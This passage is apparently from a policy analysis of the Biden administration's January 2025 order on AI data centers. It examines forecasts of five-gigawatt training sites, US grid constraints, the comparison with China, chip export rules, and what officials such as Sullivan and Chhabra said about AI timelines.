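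A second developer, Anthropic, published a similar forecast in *Build AI in America* (2025), released on 21 July, after Biden had left office. The company expected to use a two-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2027 and a five-gigawatt one in 2028, if the country could supply the power. It estimated that the handful of American companies competing at the frontier would together need 20–25 GW for training by 2028, out of at least 50 GW for all AI in the United States. Going from two gigawatts to five in a year is 2.5-fold growth. Working backward at that rate gives about 0.3 GW in 2025, the size of the enlarged Colossus, so Anthropic's forecast is close to the middle row of the table with the higher starting point.

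Anthropic said that other leading developers and experts also expected a single model to need a five-gigawatt data center by 2028–2030. For the developers, it cited an October 2024 article by the law firm DLA Piper on what leading AI companies expected, and for the experts, a paper that IFP published the same month. A later IFP paper illustrated the need with the reported Microsoft and OpenAI plan. The figure therefore had fewer separate origins than its many appearances suggest. Anthropic's internal projection may be a separate origin, but many of the other appearances trace back to what Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly wanted to build.

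Researchers outside the companies gave lower figures for 2028. The research organization RAND estimated that training could demand up to one gigawatt in a single location by 2028 and eight by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. At a steady rate, demand would grow about 2.8-fold a year between those dates and pass five gigawatts around the middle of 2029. Another study projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need nine gigawatts in June 2030, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported. EPRI found that the power needed by leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year since 2019. At that rate, a machine needing nine gigawatts in June 2030 would follow one needing a little over two in mid-2028.

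These forecasts are independent of the companies' plans but not entirely of one another, since they extend similar trends in chips and training runs. They put five gigawatts a year or two later than Chhabra did. Construction since then has been closer to his date than the lower forecasts implied. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the record at about one gigawatt in November 2026. If that pace continued, the record would reach five gigawatts in the autumn of 2028. However, the record counts a site's total power, whatever it is used for, and a company may train its largest model on only part of a site.

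### Whether officials had a forecast of their own

By January 2025, the White House had held OpenAI's document for almost four months. In press accounts of his briefing, Chhabra cited no government forecast of the power needed for training, and neither did Della Rocca in his interview with ChinaTalk. Della Rocca said the order offered a way to build on "the timelines that we expect leading developers will ultimately need." Allen, who had talked with people in the administration, told CSIS listeners that the policy was meant to let AI companies build what they had told investors they would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on. These descriptions all start from what the companies intended to do, though the NSC could have had an estimate that it never published.

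The public statistics support Della Rocca's conclusion that training would soon need gigawatts, but not the specific figure of five, since small changes in the assumptions can produce two or ten. Officials most likely took the number from the companies and found it plausible given the trend. That check was limited because the trend records what leading developers had already spent on computing. It could show that their plans were consistent with past behavior, but not that the developers would be able to carry them out or would still want to in 2028.

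The companies had reason to give a large number, because their requests for government help became more urgent the bigger the sites seemed likely to be. According to *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers* (Meyer, 2024), OpenAI wanted the government to help streamline construction, while experts doubted that anyone could supply so much power. Anthropic asked for leases on Defense and Energy Department land, faster environmental reviews and federal partnerships to build transmission lines, all of which were in Biden's order. It also suggested that the government could require utilities to connect projects critical to national security. OpenAI called five gigawatts illustrative, so the figure did not commit it to building anything.

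Developers also tend to announce more than they build. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute, a data center research group, expected developers to build half of the proposed sites larger than 100 megawatts, and only half of those to reach their planned capacity. About a quarter of all the planned power would then come into use. That average includes developers with far less money than Microsoft or Amazon, so it is a weak guide to any one frontier site. But it is a good reason for officials not to treat a company's plan as a forecast.

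On the other hand, the companies knew their own plans better than anyone in government did, and they were spending their own money. By August 2025, EPRI could point to OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, Meta's plans for more than two gigawatts in Louisiana, and over $370 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies that year. Companies exaggerating to win permits would have had little reason to invest on this scale. The government was also risking much less. The January order provided no construction money, so believing an inflated figure would mainly have wasted staff time and left some federal land unleased. Officials could reasonably have prepared for five gigawatts without being confident that companies would need it.

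### What the number implies about future models

The forecast of five gigawatts concerns what developers will want to build. It does not imply that models trained at such sites will transform the economy or the balance of military power, since a model could become steadily better at standard tests and still be unable to do a scientist's job. Developers have enlarged their training runs because models have improved fairly regularly as the computing used to train them has increased, a pattern described by what are known as scaling laws. EPRI cited these laws as a reason to expect more growth in the near term, but it left open whether further gains would be large enough to justify the cost.

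A company could also have ordinary commercial reasons to want a very large site. If OpenAI's estimates were right, its $100 billion data center would earn back its construction cost in two and a half years, before operating expenses. That would require many paying customers, but not human-level AI. A developer might also build such a site while unsure whether the largest possible model would be worth training, because the site could be used for other work. Amazon was planning a two-gigawatt campus with Anthropic that could reportedly support one enormous training run. EPRI noted that Amazon might use it to train smaller models or serve customers if nobody needed a run that big.

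Transformative AI might also arrive without five-gigawatt sites. EPRI cited research finding that better methods had cut the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a developer could match a 2028 model a year later with a third of the computing. A forecaster could consistently expect human-level AI by 2028 and think two gigawatts would be enough to train it, or expect five-gigawatt sites and think human-level AI was decades away.

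OpenAI did connect the two. Meyer reported that its plans for large data centers were part of an effort to build AI as intelligent as people. Chhabra's argument, as the press reported it, was narrower. According to KSL, he said that the most powerful models should be trained and stored in the United States, and he illustrated the danger with what existing systems could already do in military applications, cyberattacks and weapons engineering. Those concerns gave him a reason to want the data centers in the country even if AI improved only gradually.

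### Technical doubts about a single large site

A five-gigawatt training run may not have to take place in a single data center. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models across several data centers in separate metropolitan areas, and Google has reportedly linked training sites 15 to 50 miles apart, according to EPRI. The sites have to keep exchanging updates so that they all work on the same weights. This requires the developer to install a lot of fiber, and training becomes less efficient as distances grow. Still, EPRI concluded that signals could in principle travel fast enough to synchronize data centers thousands of miles apart.

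In October 2025, Epoch AI described how a developer could spread a ten-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites across thousands of kilometers. Each site would need a little over 0.8 GW on average. The country would still have to generate the same amount of power, but no local grid would have to deliver several gigawatts to one customer. Epoch AI still thought developers would probably build multi-gigawatt data centers first, and EPRI suggested that developers may not yet have run out of places with good grid connections. Distributed training was therefore more a fallback for companies that couldn't find enough power in one place than a reason to expect them to stop looking for it by 2028.

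The Chinese developer DeepSeek raised a different doubt in early 2025. Its V3 model matched or outperformed Meta's Llama 3 405B on standard tests after using about a tenth as much computing for training. EPRI estimated that this training took only three megawatts of power. Such savings come from better training methods, so the formula's term for chip efficiency does not capture them. If other developers could do the same, they might not need to keep quadrupling their computing.

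EPRI gave two reasons to expect them to keep growing anyway. Methods had been improving for a decade while the computing used for training kept rising, and every large American cloud company announced higher AI spending for 2025 after DeepSeek released its R1 model that January. When the same amount of computing produces a better model, a company may decide to buy more computing. This argument depends on larger runs still producing better results. If models stopped improving with scale, better methods would only bring developers to that point sooner. EPRI saw little evidence of such a plateau in August 2025.

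Money is a more certain limit on growth, though perhaps not by 2028. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, and the cost of training frontier models had been growing 2.4-fold a year. EPRI calculated that if this growth continued, a single training cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. It considered a slowdown almost certain by the 2030s and could not rule out an earlier one.

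Computing could also shift from training to inference. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, perform better when they use more computing as they run. A developer might therefore gain more from running such a model for longer than from training a larger one, and could spread the extra computing over many ordinary data centers. Anthropic noted that many people expected inference to use roughly as much computing and energy as training in the coming years, or more. EPRI reported that OpenAI and Google had recently divided their power about equally between the two.

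Training would not necessarily shrink as a result. Reasoning models need extra training, which also gives better results with scale, and a company that spends heavily on running a model has reason to invest in making it better first. But EPRI noted that this training may use different equipment from earlier methods and may be easier to spread over several sites. It also expected companies to use their expensive chips for other work whenever a large training run ended. A developer could still want a five-gigawatt data center in 2028, as Chhabra predicted, and use it mostly to serve customers.

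## The argument that a power shortage could cost the United States its lead

A single five-gigawatt site would use only a small part of the national supply. But when Sullivan presented the October memorandum at the National Defense University on 24 October 2024, he warned that the United States could fall behind unless it built AI infrastructure quickly and connected "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of new clean power within a few years.

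The low end of that range, 10 GW, is less than 1 percent of the country's generating capacity, using CSIS's figure of 1,250 GW, and the high end, 300 GW, is almost a quarter. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* put the total slightly higher, at 1,318 GW, and found that it had grown by 172 GW since 2010. At the high end, Sullivan wanted more new capacity in a few years than the country had gained in well over a decade. American companies have built that fast before, adding over 220 GW of gas-fired plants between 2001 and 2005, but he was asking for clean power. A solar farm produces perhaps a quarter of its maximum output on average, so meeting 40 GW of constant demand from solar alone would take about 160 GW of panels, plus batteries. This difference between capacity and average output may explain part of the range, though Sullivan did not say what mix of plants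 he assumed.

Lael Brainard, who ran the National Economic Council, made an economic case in a White House statement the same day, writing that the United States had developed critical technologies before and then seen them move offshore for lack of public support. She listed computing power for frontier models among the most pressing needs. On the day of the January order, Biden promised in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) that America would not be "out-built." Vice President Kamala Harris, in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), said the order would provide the data centers and power needed to keep the country's competitive advantage.

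None of them set out the argument step by step, but their statements suggest this version. The American lead depends on training the best models, which takes very large amounts of computing. In the United States, electricity limits the supply of computing more than chips or money do. Companies that can't get enough power at home will build abroad, and the country where they train a model has the most control over who can secure, inspect and use it. A shortage could therefore lead American companies to train weaker models at home, or equally good ones somewhere less safe.

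### What a lead could mean

A country's lead in AI could mean that its companies train the best models, that it has the most computing within its borders, or that its firms and armed forces use AI the most. Brainard wrote that leadership in the most advanced models would be vital to national security. Biden's promise not to be out-built was about infrastructure. Sullivan emphasized use, warning that the United States could have the best models and still lose its advantage to competitors who deployed theirs faster. In the Federal Register text of the January order, Biden described competitors racing to lead in both "AI development and adoption."

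If leading means having the best model, the lead depends by definition on training it. If leading means adopting AI most widely, the lead depends much less on training. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* criticizes national security officials for treating competition with China as a sprint to AGI that will be over in a few years. It predicts a marathon, won by the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy and government. Sullivan's worry about slow deployment also suggests that adoption matters, because an army that takes two years to put a new model to use gains little from training it one year before its rivals.

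The argument for caring about the best model anyway is that it can help its owner stay ahead. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argued that a stronger model brings in more customers and revenue and gives its developer better tools for building the next one. A lead of a few months could grow if that effect is strong, but if it is weak, rivals may catch up before the lead has made much difference. Sullivan said he had to prepare for the whole range of expert views on AI progress. He told his audience that some experts expected AI to improve exponentially, perhaps transforming the world well within the decade, while others thought progress had slowed or soon would.

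Adoption takes power too, but often in different places. According to CSIS, data centers keep expanding in Northern Virginia, where power is very hard to get, because companies that serve users need good fiber connections and short delays. Federal sites chosen for frontier training would do little to meet that need. An official who mainly wanted the country to lead in adoption would have put more effort into ordinary grids near cities and less into remote training sites.

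### Computing and the DeepSeek objection

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model days after Biden signed the January order. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, had already matched a five-month-old Meta model with about a tenth of the computing. If a company without access to the best American chips could do this on a few megawatts, perhaps neither computing nor power would protect the American lead.

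But DeepSeek had matched an existing model, which is easier than building one better than any that exists. If computing needs keep falling by about two-thirds a year, the rate EPRI cited, a developer with a fifth of the leader's computing could match a leading model about a year and a half later, and one with a tenth could do so in a little over two years. DeepSeek did far better than this average, so having more computing might give American developers a shorter lead than the calculation suggests. They would still have some lead, since they can adopt the same methods and apply them to more chips.

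CSIS treated DeepSeek's gains as a sudden improvement of the kind to be expected in a fast-growing industry, and told policymakers to look past "short-term perturbations." Companies' spending since then supports that view of what they would do, but doesn't show that they were right to expect better models in return. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on security policy, expected the gap between American and Chinese capabilities to widen if technical trends held and export controls increasingly held China back. Its forecast therefore depended as much on keeping chips from China as on finding power at home.

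The objection is weaker if leading means having the most computing or making the most use of AI. Cheaper training does not change who has the most chips, and it could increase demand for computing by making AI affordable to more users. DeepSeek mainly cast doubt on the claim that a country can keep the best models to itself for long by building the biggest data centers.

### Whether power was the limit

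Joseph Majkut said on the CSIS podcast that the largest cloud companies had plenty of cash but could not spend it quickly enough. Gregory Allen put their planned capital spending for 2025 at about $300 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the biggest American technology companies' 2026 spending on computing at roughly $670 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP.

Whether chips or power ran short first is harder to settle. CSIS called electricity the "binding constraint" on American computing, meaning that more of anything else would not help without more power. It claimed that the hyperscalers could not power all the chips they already had, and reported waits of up to seven years for electricity in Northern Virginia. When xAI faced a long wait in Memphis, it rented portable gas generators, which cost far more to run per unit of electricity than a large power plant. xAI would probably not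 have paid that much more for power if it had been short of chips.

Total generating capacity had grown since 2010, but CSIS found that reliable capacity had not, and may have shrunk, as wind and solar replaced coal. Grid operators have to meet peak demand, so they count only the share of a plant's capacity that is likely to be available then. PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, counts 95 percent for nuclear plants, 84 percent for coal and 78 percent for gas, but only 34 percent for onshore wind and 13 percent for solar. CSIS applied these shares to the whole country as a rough adjustment. The lack of growth in reliable capacity caused few problems while demand was flat, but it left almost no spare capacity for data centers.

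CSIS concluded that every new gigawatt of data center demand would need a new gigawatt of reliable capacity in the same region, which assumes that data centers can never reduce their power use. The shortage is worst for a limited number of hours during heat waves and winter storms, and an operator willing to slow its work or switch to batteries at those times would need less from the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommended letting operators plan for this flexibility, though owners who want their chips running all the time may be reluctant to offer it.

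Part of the shortage also came from climate policy. When a coal plant closes, new plants have to replace its output before they can supply new customers. CSIS noted that in the Environmental Protection Agency's modeling for its 2024 greenhouse gas rule, 150 GW or more of the 188 GW of coal capacity could retire by 2035. Keeping some of those plants open longer would have left more new generation for data centers. Biden had good environmental reasons for not wanting that, but a general warning about falling behind is not by itself a reason to require that the extra power be clean.

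### The Berkeley Lab forecast

The government's main forecast of data center demand, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), came out less than four weeks before the January order. Congress had asked for it in the Energy Act of 2020, as an update of a 2016 study, so the White House did not commission it to support the order. The report used earlier studies and records of equipment shipments to estimate consumption back to 2014, then gave a range of scenarios to 2028. Its bottom-up method adds up the electricity used by servers, storage, networks and supporting equipment such as cooling, instead of extrapolating from past totals.

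Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028* reports that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. It also reports a forecast that they would use 325 to 580 TWh by 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent. Spread evenly over the year, that is an increase from about 20 GW to between 37 and 66 GW. The forecast supports the "tens" in Sullivan's speech, but it supports "hundreds" only if most of the new supply comes from solar and wind farms, which produce well below their maximum most of the time.

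The percentages also depend on how much total American electricity consumption grows. Both ends of the range imply a total of a little over 4,800 TWh in 2028, about a fifth more than in 2023. If the total grew by only 10 percent (the low end of what Majkut expected), data centers using 580 TWh would account for about 13 percent of it. The forecast covers every kind of data center, including those that store photographs or process payments, and does not include an estimate of the computing needed to train a leading model.

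The study also did not show that the country would run out of power. *Data center energy demand could triple by 2028* (Plautz, 2024) reported that administration officials said they were not concerned about whether the grid could meet the demand. In *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024), the Department of Energy presented the growth as a sign of healthy investment and said it had seen the trend coming. Two months after Sullivan's warning, then, the officials who knew the grid best did not describe a national emergency. Their statements and his warning can both be true, because a country can have enough electricity overall and still be unable to deliver a gigawatt to one site by the end of 2027.

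The laboratory has since revised its work in Smith, Hubbard and Newkirk (2026), *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. The 2024 figures are useful mainly as a record of the information available to officials when Biden signed the order.

### Reasons to doubt the demand forecasts

Some forecasts used at the time look too high. On the CSIS podcast, Allen started from Sullivan's "hundreds of gigawatts" and suggested that AI might use 10, 20 or 30 percent of the American grid in five years. In Berkeley Lab's highest scenario, all data centers together would use 12 percent in 2028. The headline on Parvini's report about the order gave the 12 percent figure but not the lower end of the range.

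CSIS's bottleneck paper cites data from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, showing that more than 80 GW of American data center capacity could come into use by 2030. The paper says these sites could consume over 800 TWh a year, but 80 GW running at full power all year would use only about 700 TWh. The larger number is possible if the 80 GW excludes cooling and other overheads, but it also requires almost every site to be finished and to run close to its limit. Uptime Institute expected only about a quarter of the power planned for large sites to materialize.

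The delays are real even if the forecasts are inflated. A company that doesn't know where it can get power first has reason to apply in several places, and every application takes up engineers' time whether or not the company builds there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that power projects larger than 20 megawatts had a median wait of 30 months in 2024 for approval to connect. They then took another 35 months to start commercial operation, compared with 11 months for projects completed in 2007. Speculative projects could be one cause of these waits. If so, the shortage would be easier to fix than the forecasts suggest, but it would be just as much of a problem for a company that wants to open in two years.

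### How the dispute stands in 2026

*The Compute Coalition* gives the most detailed evidence on how much these delays matter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center over twelve years in each of ten countries. An American site was worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay reduced that value by about $550 million, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices and $338 million for the loss of typical state tax breaks. Cheap land and labor made little difference because chips and other computing equipment, which cost much the same everywhere, account for about 80 percent of capital spending.

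The researchers described their results as tentative because much of the real data is private, and they noted that 100 megawatts is no longer large enough for frontier training. Still, the finding fits companies' decisions to rent expensive generators, which make sense if a year's delay costs more than paying twice as much for power. The result also limits the argument, since a delay that costs 5.5 percent of a project's value is a good reason to hurry or build somewhere else, but not to give up on the project.

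In practice, American companies found ways around the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a typical large project took 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, compared with 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. OpenAI powered the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. Many companies installed their own gas turbines or engines, which they could usually obtain in one to two years. The researchers thought American timelines would have been closer to Germany's without this option. But on-site gas is expensive, polluting and hard to scale up to several gigawatts, and delivery times for the largest turbines had stretched to two or three years or more.

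These workarounds are evidence that power was scarce, since nobody would pay for them otherwise. But "binding constraint" is too strong, because companies could pay more to avoid the limit and keep building, and computing in the United States kept growing. CSIS's claim about chips without power is also doubtful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, and mentioned unused chips sitting in warehouses as a future possibility. By mid-2026, power was a more important cause of delay than money, but no one had shown that it limited total American computing more than the supply of chips did.

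A delay at one or two very large sites could matter if the lead means having the best model, because that depends on how soon a few such sites can open, even if total computing keeps rising. The same delay would be a small loss among hundreds of projects if the lead is measured by total computing or adoption.

### The comparison with China

China has added generation much faster than the United States. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it produced a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. American consumption was about 4,000 TWh in 2023, based on Berkeley Lab's percentages, and CSIS found almost no growth since 2007. Assuming for simplicity that American output stayed at 4,000 TWh for the whole period, China added an average of about 360 TWh a year. In Berkeley Lab's highest scenario, American data centers would need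 about 400 TWh more in 2028 than in 2023, which is about what China added every 13 months on average.

Most of the generating capacity recently added in the United States was solar and wind, which count least toward meeting peak demand. CSIS reported a record 30 GW of new solar capacity in 2024 and 5 GW of wind. By PJM's measure, those 35 GW were worth less than 6 GW of reliable supply. Companies also planned new gas plants, with nearly 30 GW due by 2030 in government data and more than 70 GW in a wider survey.

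Yet in 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing, and China had 14 percent. China was held back by a shortage of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that China produced only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and would produce 1 to 2 percent as many in 2026. They concluded that China had more than enough power and land for all the chips it could plausibly make.

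A power shortage in the United States would therefore not be enough to give China the lead in total computing. Even if American computing stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need almost two and a half years to catch up, and it would have to make or import far more chips than it could in 2026. If the United States sold it the chips, or if Chinese manufacturers improved quickly, China's abundant electricity would become a major advantage. Sullivan's warning is more convincing as a long-term worry about China having both chips and power than as a forecast for the next few years.

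A country does not need the most total computing to build one very large training site. A government that can override local opposition and direct capital to a single project could put a large share of its chips in one place and quickly find the power for them. This is one way China could compete for the best model while remaining far behind in total computing.

### Building abroad

The Biden administration used limits on chip exports as well as faster permits to keep companies from training models overseas, a combination Allen called a "one-two punch." The diffusion rule limited how many advanced chips most of the world could buy, and the January order was meant to find power for those chips at home.

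The rule put no limit on chip sales to 18 close allies and partners. In other countries, except "countries of concern" such as China, the limits depended on the buyer. The default cap was 50,000 advanced chips per country, according to the White House fact sheet, or 100,000 if the country's government signed an agreement on export controls, clean energy and security. A company based in one of those countries could buy up to 320,000 over two years if it met strict security standards. Companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for a more generous status that let them place up to 7 percent of their worldwide AI computing "in countries around the world" while, in the fact sheet's words, "keeping frontier training at home."

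These limits are small when converted into power. At the power use per chip of xAI's enlarged Colossus, 50,000 chips would use about 75 megawatts and 320,000 would use about half a gigawatt. Newer chips would use less for the same computing. Under the 7 percent limit, an American company would have needed about 14 gigawatts of computing worldwide to have a one-gigawatt site in the Gulf, and over 70 gigawatts to have a five-gigawatt site. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) concluded that one aim of the rule was to concentrate the computing for large frontier models in the United States and trusted partners.

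The exemption for allies weakens the argument about offshore building. A company short of power in Virginia could have built in Canada or Finland with no limit on the number of chips. It could also have built in another state. CSIS found that training sites, which don't have to be near users, were already moving to places with faster access to power, and that 29 states were on course to more than double their data center capacity. A regional power shortage would send many projects to other states before it sent any overseas.

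The financial model in *The Compute Coalition* partly supports the worry. It ranked the United Arab Emirates, which was not on the list of 18, first among ten countries and the United States second, with a difference of about 3.5 percent in value. Projects in the UAE took about 22 months, partly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. So a fairly small delay could change where a company prefers to build, though Finland and Canada are allies to which the rule allowed unlimited sales.

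The two measures never operated together. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its requirements. Before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster. No company had yet won a federal site under the January order.

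OpenAI later planned a large data center in the UAE under its Stargate project, as Biden's officials had predicted American companies would do if they were free to take their chips to the Gulf. But this is weak evidence that a power shortage at home drove OpenAI abroad, because it was building in Texas at the same time. Gulf governments were also offering capital, and companies often want data centers near foreign customers. The project shows that American companies will build abroad when allowed to, but it doesn't show that they would have built less abroad if power had been easier to get in the United States.

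### Why the location of training might matter

Biden's officials feared most that an adversary would obtain a powerful model. In the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited intelligence assessments that advanced AI could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. Training a model in the United States puts the data center, the staff and the model's weights under American law. Phillips-Robins and colleagues added that a government can more easily inspect, tax and regulate a company with expensive equipment on its territory, and that a country relying on foreign data centers could lose access to them in a crisis.

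Location alone does not determine who can steal or control a model, however. A model's weights are stored as a file, so spies can steal them from a data center in Ohio as well as from one in Abu Dhabi. Phillips-Robins and colleagues noted that a data center Microsoft builds in Kenya remains largely foreign-operated, and that the Kenyan government would not automatically control the models inside. The diffusion rule allowed companies to store and use the weights of advanced closed models around the world if they met security standards. If those standards were enough to protect a finished model, it is not obvious why they could not have protected one during training.

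There are some reasons to prefer a secure site in a reliable country, which could include a close ally, for training in particular. A training site holds early versions of the model, along with the code and methods used to make it, which may be worth more to a rival than one set of weights. Foreign staff and a host government could have months of physical access. A host can also shut down a site or seize it, although after a seizure it would have to run the equipment without the owner's help. These reasons matter most for the best model. A country can use AI widely without having trained it at home if its access is secure.

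The war between the United States and Iran has since strengthened the case for caution. After it broke out, the Iranian military publicly threatened AI sites in the region, including OpenAI's in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cited an estimate that war insurance there had become nineteen times as expensive, at $5 million for $100 million of coverage. In their model, a long war that delayed construction by a year and raised costs would drop the UAE from first place to sixth. Biden's officials had worried more about theft and dependence than about missiles, but a data center within range of an enemy's drones is insecure even if it is well protected against theft.

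Keeping training in the United States would not have given the government all the control it wanted. A developer that arranged its own power supply on private land in Texas could train the world's most capable model there without accepting the January order's security standards or model testing.

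## What officials said about when powerful AI would arrive

Officials could want the world's most capable model trained under their rules without expecting it to match a human being. The scaling expectation is only a forecast of how large training sites will become. A planner at a Texas utility might share this forecast because three companies have each asked her for two gigawatts, but still think that they are wasting their money and that building in Texas rather than Abu Dhabi makes no difference to national security.

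The strategic expectation is that where companies train their models matters to national security. Someone who defends military computer networks might hold it because he expects the next models to find software flaws faster than any human team. That would be reason enough to want them trained under American law. He could still think it will be decades before such models can run a laboratory or argue a case in court, and so reject the human-level expectation, that AGI will arrive within a few years.

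Phrases such as "powerful AI" and "the next few years" fit all three expectations. To tell which one a speaker held, it helps to know what he was predicting, whether the prediction was his own, and whether he made it in office or later.

### Forecasts of electricity demand

Tarun Chhabra told reporters that "we expect" five gigawatts by around 2028, according to the full quotation that Parvini gives. The companies may have supplied the figure, but with those words he adopted it on behalf of the administration. This is direct evidence that, on the day Biden signed the order, the NSC staff expected this scaling.

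On that call, Chhabra also made the security case, saying that domestic data centers for "training and operating powerful AI models" would help the country develop AI safely and use it for national security (Nagle, 2025, *Biden to issue executive order to bolster AI infrastructure in the US*). He did not say how powerful the models would be or when they would arrive, and his examples of military and cyber dangers came from existing systems. He clearly expected AI to matter strategically, though he may have been describing the present as much as predicting the future. Neither Nagle nor Parvini quotes him predicting human-level AI.

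Nagle reports that officials on the call also gave more ordinary reasons for the order: high costs, power constraints and slow permits, which together meant long waits to bring a data center into use. These reasons are not specific to AI, and a government could also give them for helping to build steel mills.

After leaving government, Ben Della Rocca told ChinaTalk that he expected frontier training runs to need gigawatts of power "within the next few years." This was a forecast about electricity, not about when powerful AI would arrive. He said the country would need gigawatt-scale sites to keep its lead "assuming the current paradigm of AI training continues," but he did not say how likely he thought it was to continue.

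Della Rocca added that AI's significant impact on national security, the economy and scientific progress had become clear to the administration. Della Rocca was repeating the strategic expectation, again without giving a date for any particular ability.

The host, Jordan Schneider, brought up AGI. He suggested that a company need not worry about a lawsuit four years later, because "we'll have AGI by then." Later he asked whether geothermal power could be ready in time, given that AGI was coming soon. Della Rocca answered the second question with a schedule for geothermal plants, and neither accepted nor disputed Schneider's claims about AGI. Tim Fist of IFP then said that American AI companies believed their models could reshape the balance of economic and military power within a few years. Della Rocca, the order's main drafter, made no such prediction in the conversation, though someone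 who remembered it only loosely could easily credit him with one.

His silence is not evidence that he doubted it, either. Schneider had invited him to talk about energy, and an expert on permits might avoid the subject of AGI whatever he thought of it.

### Sullivan's public statements in office

Jake Sullivan was the most senior of these officials and spoke about AI most often. In his October 2024 speech at the National Defense University, where he warned about falling behind on electric power, he said AI differed from earlier technologies in the speed of its development, the uncertainty of its direction, and the leading role of private companies.

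Sullivan illustrated the speed with protein folding. By 2018, researchers had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of work on a single one. By 2022, Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions. He asked the officers in his audience to imagine the same pace of change in nuclear physics, rocketry or stealth. The example supports the strategic expectation well, since an AI system that brought similar progress to stealth aircraft could change the military balance. But DeepMind's system did one scientific task extremely well and could not do most of a biologist's other work.

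Sullivan refused to choose between the experts who expected rapid change within the decade and those who expected a slowdown. He explained that the second group still considered AI important but thought that applying existing systems would matter most for the foreseeable future. He called the degree of uncertainty "unprecedented" and said the government had to prepare for every possibility in "2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond." He was listing years the government should plan for, not predicting when powerful AI would arrive.

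Sullivan came closer to a dated prediction when he quoted Biden's frequent remark that the next ten years would bring more technological change than the last fifty. "He's right," Sullivan said. But Biden was talking about technology in general, and a decade is much longer than AI companies were then predicting it would take to reach AGI.

In December, four weeks before the January order, Sullivan told the political scientist Ian Bremmer that "the one thing that makes me nervous" was whether the country could deploy clean energy fast enough to power the computing it needed to stay at the cutting edge of AI (GZERO Media, *An Interview with outgoing US National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan*, 2024). This suggests that he was personally concerned about power and not just lending his name to a staff project. It does not suggest that he had a date in mind for human-level AI, because a country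 can worry about staying at the cutting edge however advanced AI is.

Sullivan made his most sweeping statement on 13 January 2025, in one of his last appearances before the White House press. A reporter asked him to name the greatest geopolitical threat facing the United States, according to the official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (Jean-Pierre and Sullivan, 2025). Sullivan said he could point to China or Russia, but instead he described the "scale, pace, and breathtaking speed" with which AI was going to transform the world as the most consequential thing happening in it. He added that AI would work either for the United States or against it, and that the stakes would be profound if China determined its future.

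The Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025) based its headline on Sullivan's answer, but he had avoided calling AI a threat. He had described it as an opportunity too, with the danger lying mostly in who controlled it. He also gave no date. "Breathtaking speed" could mean that AI would transform the world in three years or in fifteen, since either would be fast compared with electricity or the internet.

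At the same briefing, a reporter asked why the administration was announcing so much in its final days, including the diffusion rule, which set new limits on AI chips. Sullivan said officials had worked on the rule for almost a year and that it was complicated enough to take until the end. His explanation covers only that rule, but the January order's history also goes back at least to the September 2024 meeting with AI and power companies. The timing of the announcements therefore may not mean that officials had recently become alarmed.

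Biden spoke at the State Department that afternoon. In the passage Nagle quotes, he said AI had the power to reshape economies, governments and entire societies, and that the United States and its closest allies had to lead. Like Sullivan, he made a very large claim about AI's importance without saying when it would come true.

That month, Sullivan came closest to saying he expected human-level AI on the press call about chip exports, when he repeated the leading developers' forecast of AI better than humans at physics and biology. He probably wouldn't have repeated the forecast if he thought it was absurd. But he used it to explain export controls, which would make sense even if he thought there was only a modest chance that the developers were right.

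### The Axios interview

With three days left in office, Sullivan phoned Axios with what its reporters called a "catastrophic" warning. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* opens with the claim that the next few years will determine whether AI leads to catastrophe and whether China or the United States wins the AI arms race. This is the closest any of his January statements comes to a short timeline, but it is the reporters' summary, not a direct quotation.

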